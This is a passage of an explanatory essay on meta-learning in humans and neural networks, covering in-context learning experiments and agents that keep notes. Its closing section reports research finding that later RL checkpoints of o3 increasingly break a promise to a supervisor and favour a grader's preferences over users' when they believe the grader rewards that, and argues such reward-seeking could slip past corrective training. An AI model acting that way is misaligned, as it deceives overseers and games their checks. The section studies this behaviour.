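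The hybrid learned people's typical mistakes on the invented language without anyone listing them beforehand. It scored −343.6 and the best earlier network scored −349.2, a gap of 5.6 points, which is less than the eight Lake and Baroni had required before calling one model better than another. On Shepard's categories, the hybrid got 87% correct, while the young adults it was modelling got 79%.

The hybrid is strong evidence that simple Bayesian models miss some regular pattern in people's answers. Because the network got its learning habits from adults' answers, the hybrid is not evidence about where people's own habits come from. Lake and colleagues caution that the two stages do not describe how children develop.

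### What the slow loop could stand for

Some experiments show the slow loop directly. Harlow's monkeys got faster over hundreds of problems, and the rodents with blocked connections show that such learning depends on changes in the brain during training. But the adults who uncovered tiles or learned invented words were already good at the task before the experiment began. The networks that match them describe what adults can do, and Lake and Baroni state that they are not modelling how adults acquired their skill.

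Childhood may be the human counterpart of training a network across tasks, since children meet many related tasks. However, the networks in these studies trained on from thousands of tasks to a million, nearly all of one narrow kind.

Griffiths compares the slow loop to evolution. Natural selection would have favoured ancestors who could learn to recognise a tiger from a few examples, because those who needed thousands would not have survived. But natural selection works with much cruder feedback than a network's training does. It acts on which animals survive and reproduce, while training calculates how much each weight contributed to an error.

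The third possibility is culture. Griffiths points out that people cannot copy what they know directly into one another's brains, so they pass it on through teaching, language and institutions. He describes how a population could in effect carry out Bayesian inference even if each person believes only one thing. Suppose half of a fishing village thinks that fish bite best at dawn and half thinks dusk, and this season's catch is three times as probable if the dawn believers are right. If children choose whom to learn from in proportion to how probable each adult's belief made the catch, about 75% of the next generation will believe in dawn. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, starting from even odds, but nobody in the village has to calculate it. A child there would start with a useful bias that came neither from personal practice nor from genes. The tasks in Jagadish and colleagues' study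 come from a language model trained on human writing, so their network's slow loop is perhaps closest to culture.

A good fit does not show which of these histories is right, or even that the network solves a task as people do. Lake and colleagues mention Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on people's answers from many psychology experiments. Critics argue that it predicts a person's next answer partly from patterns in that person's earlier answers, without engaging with the task. The hybrid mostly avoids this problem because it receives the correct answers to earlier questions but generally not people's replies.

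The most informative tests change the task after the fit, as Kumar and colleagues did with their matched boards and Goodale and Mascarenhas did with their new phrases. To study how people acquire their biases, Lake and colleagues suggest starting a network with whatever structure is plausibly inborn, then training it on experience like a child's, such as video from cameras worn on children's heads. Researchers could then compare the network with children at several ages as well as with adults.

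## Language models that learn from their input

The networks that psychologists compare with people usually practise one narrow kind of task, such as learning invented languages or uncovering coloured tiles. A large language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, but the texts come from so many sources that predicting them amounts to practising many different tasks.

### How predicting text becomes practice at learning

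To a language model, a web page resembles a small task with its own examples and feedback. Suppose a page lists French words with their meanings: *oiseau* is bird, *chien* is dog, *chat* is cat, and *poisson* comes next. To predict the word after *poisson*, the model has to infer that the page is a list of translations. Other pages contain quiz answers, football results or rhyming verse. Each has its own pattern, which the model can often find only in the earlier part of the page. After each prediction, the actual next word shows whether the model was right.

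Training adjusts the weights *w* to minimise the penalty

$$-\sum_t \ln P_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where *x_t* is the word at position *t*. A model that uses the list might give "fish" a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. If it ignored the earlier lines and gave "fish" a probability of 0.001, the penalty would be 6.9. Over a vast number of pages, training favours weights that let the model work out what kind of text it has in front of it.

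Hochreiter and colleagues' recurrent network learned in much the same way, receiving the previous correct answer with each new question. Ordinary text already contains the previous answers. Irie and Lake connect the two, noting that language models combine the main ingredients of meta-learning: a sequence to predict, feedback and varied data. Unlike the recurrent network, language models train on tasks that nobody designed.

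Language models' ability to learn from their input became widely known in 2020 through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In it, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put a few worked examples of a task, such as translations or sums, in its input, and it answered a new one without any change to its weights. They called this in-context learning and described it as the inner loop of meta-learning, with training on text as the outer loop. Griffiths and colleagues also regard it as a form of meta-learning.

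A few French words with their meanings may only show GPT-3 which of its existing abilities to use, though, without teaching it any French. To find out what produces in-context learning, researchers need to control all of a model's training data, so they train small networks from scratch on invented material.

### Varied and repetitive practice

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave the same kind of practice to people and to small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer can draw on any earlier part of its input when it processes a new part.

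Seven pictures and seven digits alternated around a ring, with another picture in the centre. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the central picture, and the correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from that copy. Participants did not know this rule, but they saw the correct digit after each answer. They could succeed by working out the rule or by memorising which digit went with each picture.

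Four groups of 30 people saw the pictures with different frequencies. The probability of the picture ranked *r* was proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}.$$

When α is 0, every picture is equally likely, and when α is 4, a single picture comes up about 92% of the time. By the end of training, all four groups did about equally well, averaging 86%. Two tests without feedback then measured what they had learned. In one, every picture was new, so only the rule could help. In the other, the central picture was familiar but did not appear in the ring, so only memory could help. Guessing would give a score of about 10%.

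| Practice | People, new pictures | People, from memory | Transformers, new pictures | Transformers, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied (α = 0) | 85.7% | 7.3% | about 100% | about 10% |
| Repetitive (α = 4) | 17.0% | 97.4% | about 10% | nearly 100% |

Varied practice taught both people and networks to use the information in front of them, and repetitive practice taught them to remember. Only 5 of 127 people scored well on tests of both skills. A preregistered replication gave the same results. When half the practice was varied and half repetitive, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

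The order of practice mattered only for people. People who started with the varied half did better on new pictures than those who started with the repetitive half, and just as well from memory. Transformers forgot whatever they had learned in the first half.

These results fit Riopelle's finding that monkeys trained on only six pairs of objects did no better on new problems. But varied training is not enough without a suitable network design. Two other types of network, including the one Hochreiter and colleagues had used, learned the training task but never picked up the rule in this experiment.

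The experiment varied only the pictures and kept the rule the same. It therefore explains why a learner comes to rely on its input instead of its memory, but not how a language model handles a rule it has not seen before.

### Two kinds of learning in one network

In another set of experiments, the rule changed from task to task. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) compare in-context learning with in-weight learning, the ordinary kind in which errors change a network's weights. They wanted to explain why people sometimes learn better from examples grouped by type and sometimes from examples in mixed order.

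When a simple rule separates two categories, such as short lines in one and long lines in the other, people tend to learn better from grouped examples. Mixed examples work better if the category depends on two features at once, such as length and angle. In a related experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour determining the column and the animal determining the row, or the other way round. They practised 9 of the 25 combinations and then had to place the other 16. When examples that shared a colour or an animal came together, 47 of 58 people (81%) could do this, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) when the order was random.

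Russin and colleagues gave the grid task to a transformer with no earlier practice. It could learn the nine examples only by changing its weights, and it did better when they were mixed, because grouping made it forget the first group while it learned the second. It could not place the unseen combinations in either case. The researchers then trained the network on 12,000 similar tasks, each with its own arrangement of colours and animals. With its weights frozen, it placed nearly all the unseen combinations in a new task after nine grouped examples, and it did better with grouped examples than with mixed ones, as people did.

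When Russin and colleagues let the weights change again, the two kinds of learning affected each other through the network's errors. A network that does well from the examples in its input changes its weights very little, because the correction from training is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. When the examples are enough, *p* might be 0.98 and the correction 0.02. When they are not, *p* might be 0.2 and the correction 0.8, which is 40 times as large.

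This explains both effects of order. On tasks with a simple rule, in-context learning succeeds and grouping the examples helps. To remove the simple rule, Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates. In-context learning then failed, the weights changed a lot, and mixed examples worked better. Nobody has tested whether people also do better with mixed examples on the rotated grid.

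The same mechanism produces a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering. When Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the network's access to earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but remembered more once the examples were gone. Similarly, when people have more to hold in mind, they learn more slowly but remember better later.

The network's preference for grouped examples is weaker evidence about people than it looks, because all 12,000 of its practice tasks had grouped examples. But the language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no such practice, also did better on the grid task with grouped examples, and they did badly on the turned grid. Russin and colleagues suspect the language models' preference comes from ordinary writing, which often puts related things together. In people, the preference might come from experience or from the way the brain works.

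### What a deployed model keeps

In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Pavlick compares the network's long practice to playing board games. A person takes a while to figure out their first game, but by their hundredth they can pick up the rules quickly.

The comparison fits a language model in training better than one in use. A deployed model normally starts every task with the same weights and a cleared input, so playing 99 games does not make it better at the hundredth. Letting the weights change during use might not fix this. If Russin and colleagues' result applies to large models, a model that learned a game easily from its input would make few errors and so store little in its weights.

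To use what it learns on one task in another, a system has to record it. It can keep notes to include in its next input, save programs to reuse, or search a store of earlier work. Researchers often build such records into agents, systems in which a language model takes actions step by step. An early example is Reflexion (2023), which writes criticisms of its own mistakes and consults them on later attempts.

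In *Learn Like Humans*, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested giving a language model notes based on past failures. Like many meta-learning papers, theirs cites human learning as a motivation, in this case the finding that students learn best when they combine general principles with step-by-step procedures. In their system, one model answers a set of questions, and another examines each wrong answer alongside the correct one. The second model groups the failures by topic and type of question, then writes short warnings or hints about reasoning for each group. The system adds these to the prompt for later questions.

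Here are the scores of GPT-3.5, by then a very old model, when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

| Notes in the prompt | Reading and arithmetic | School maths in several languages | General knowledge | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 35.0 | 64.0 | 11.8 |
| Short warnings | 63.5 | 37.6 | 60.7 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning hints | 65.2 | 37.0 | 64.0 | 12.7 |
| Both | 63.8 | 35.2 | 64.2 | 12.7 |
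| Whichever worked best for each category | 68.4 | 39.4 | 65.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the gains were small, and the warnings lowered the general-knowledge score by 3.3 points. Giving the model both kinds of note rarely worked better than giving it one, which does not fit the idea about students. Choosing notes separately for each category of question worked best. Knowledge from earlier tasks is useful only to someone who can tell where it applies, which was the difficulty Gick and Holyoak's students had. The warnings helped on all four tests when the model reasoned step by step, so a note's benefit also depends on how the model uses it.

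The gain in graduate science is the largest but the least convincing. The test set for this method was a tenth of 448 questions, so a score of 20% means only about nine correct answers. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The notes may mostly have helped the model give its answers in a usable form.

The notes are evidence of near transfer, because they came from questions in the same collection as the test. They also relied on someone supplying the correct answers. The system went through only one round of note-taking, so the experiment cannot show whether learning gets easier over repeated rounds.

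Records can also be wrong or incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 carried a false theory from one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game into the next, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on the same test left out too much.

Old knowledge can override what a learner sees. In a third test, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield put a familiar picture in the centre and arranged the ring so that the rule gave a different digit from the one people had memorised. The more repetitive the practice had been, the more often both people and transformers gave the old digit. Neither answer was wrong in that test, but a system with stored notes would face the same choice whenever the world had changed since it wrote them.

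### A strategy nobody wanted

After learning to predict text, leading models go through reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, where automatic graders score their answers. Skills that raise scores on many tasks, such as careful checking, should transfer well to new ones. Working out what a grader rewards should also transfer well, though developers don't intend to teach it.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A well-known program for playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that considers cheating on a coding test but decides against it because the grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

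The two motives are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other described the reverse. They used training because the model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

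Researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

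The late version might have absorbed the documents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues also used documents about coding style, such as which of two ways to write a loop someone preferred. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, but their choices changed little when the conflict was between two other parties. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The released o3 also had safety training, so these figures do not describe it.

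One reason this strategy might spread is that it works on many tasks. Suppose that every time a strategy earns a reward, its weight grows by 1%. Training consists of 1,000 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task grows only in those rounds, while pleasing the grader works in all of them and grows about 21,000-fold. Suppose also that pleasing the grader starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick:

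| Kinds of task | Weight of each trick | Weight of pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 28 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21 |

With four or more kinds of task, the general strategy does better than the tricks, even with the same amount of training. Baxter's theory has a similar logic, in which the work of finding what tasks have in common is spread across them.

These numbers are only an illustration, but *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion through a more careful analysis. Using a toy mathematical model, it finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first, though the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common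 during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could be used to test arguments of this kind, which are still mostly qualitative.

The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone is not enough to produce it. Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's.

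When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers usually add training tasks on which the right and wrong lessons lead to different answers. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on the new tasks too.
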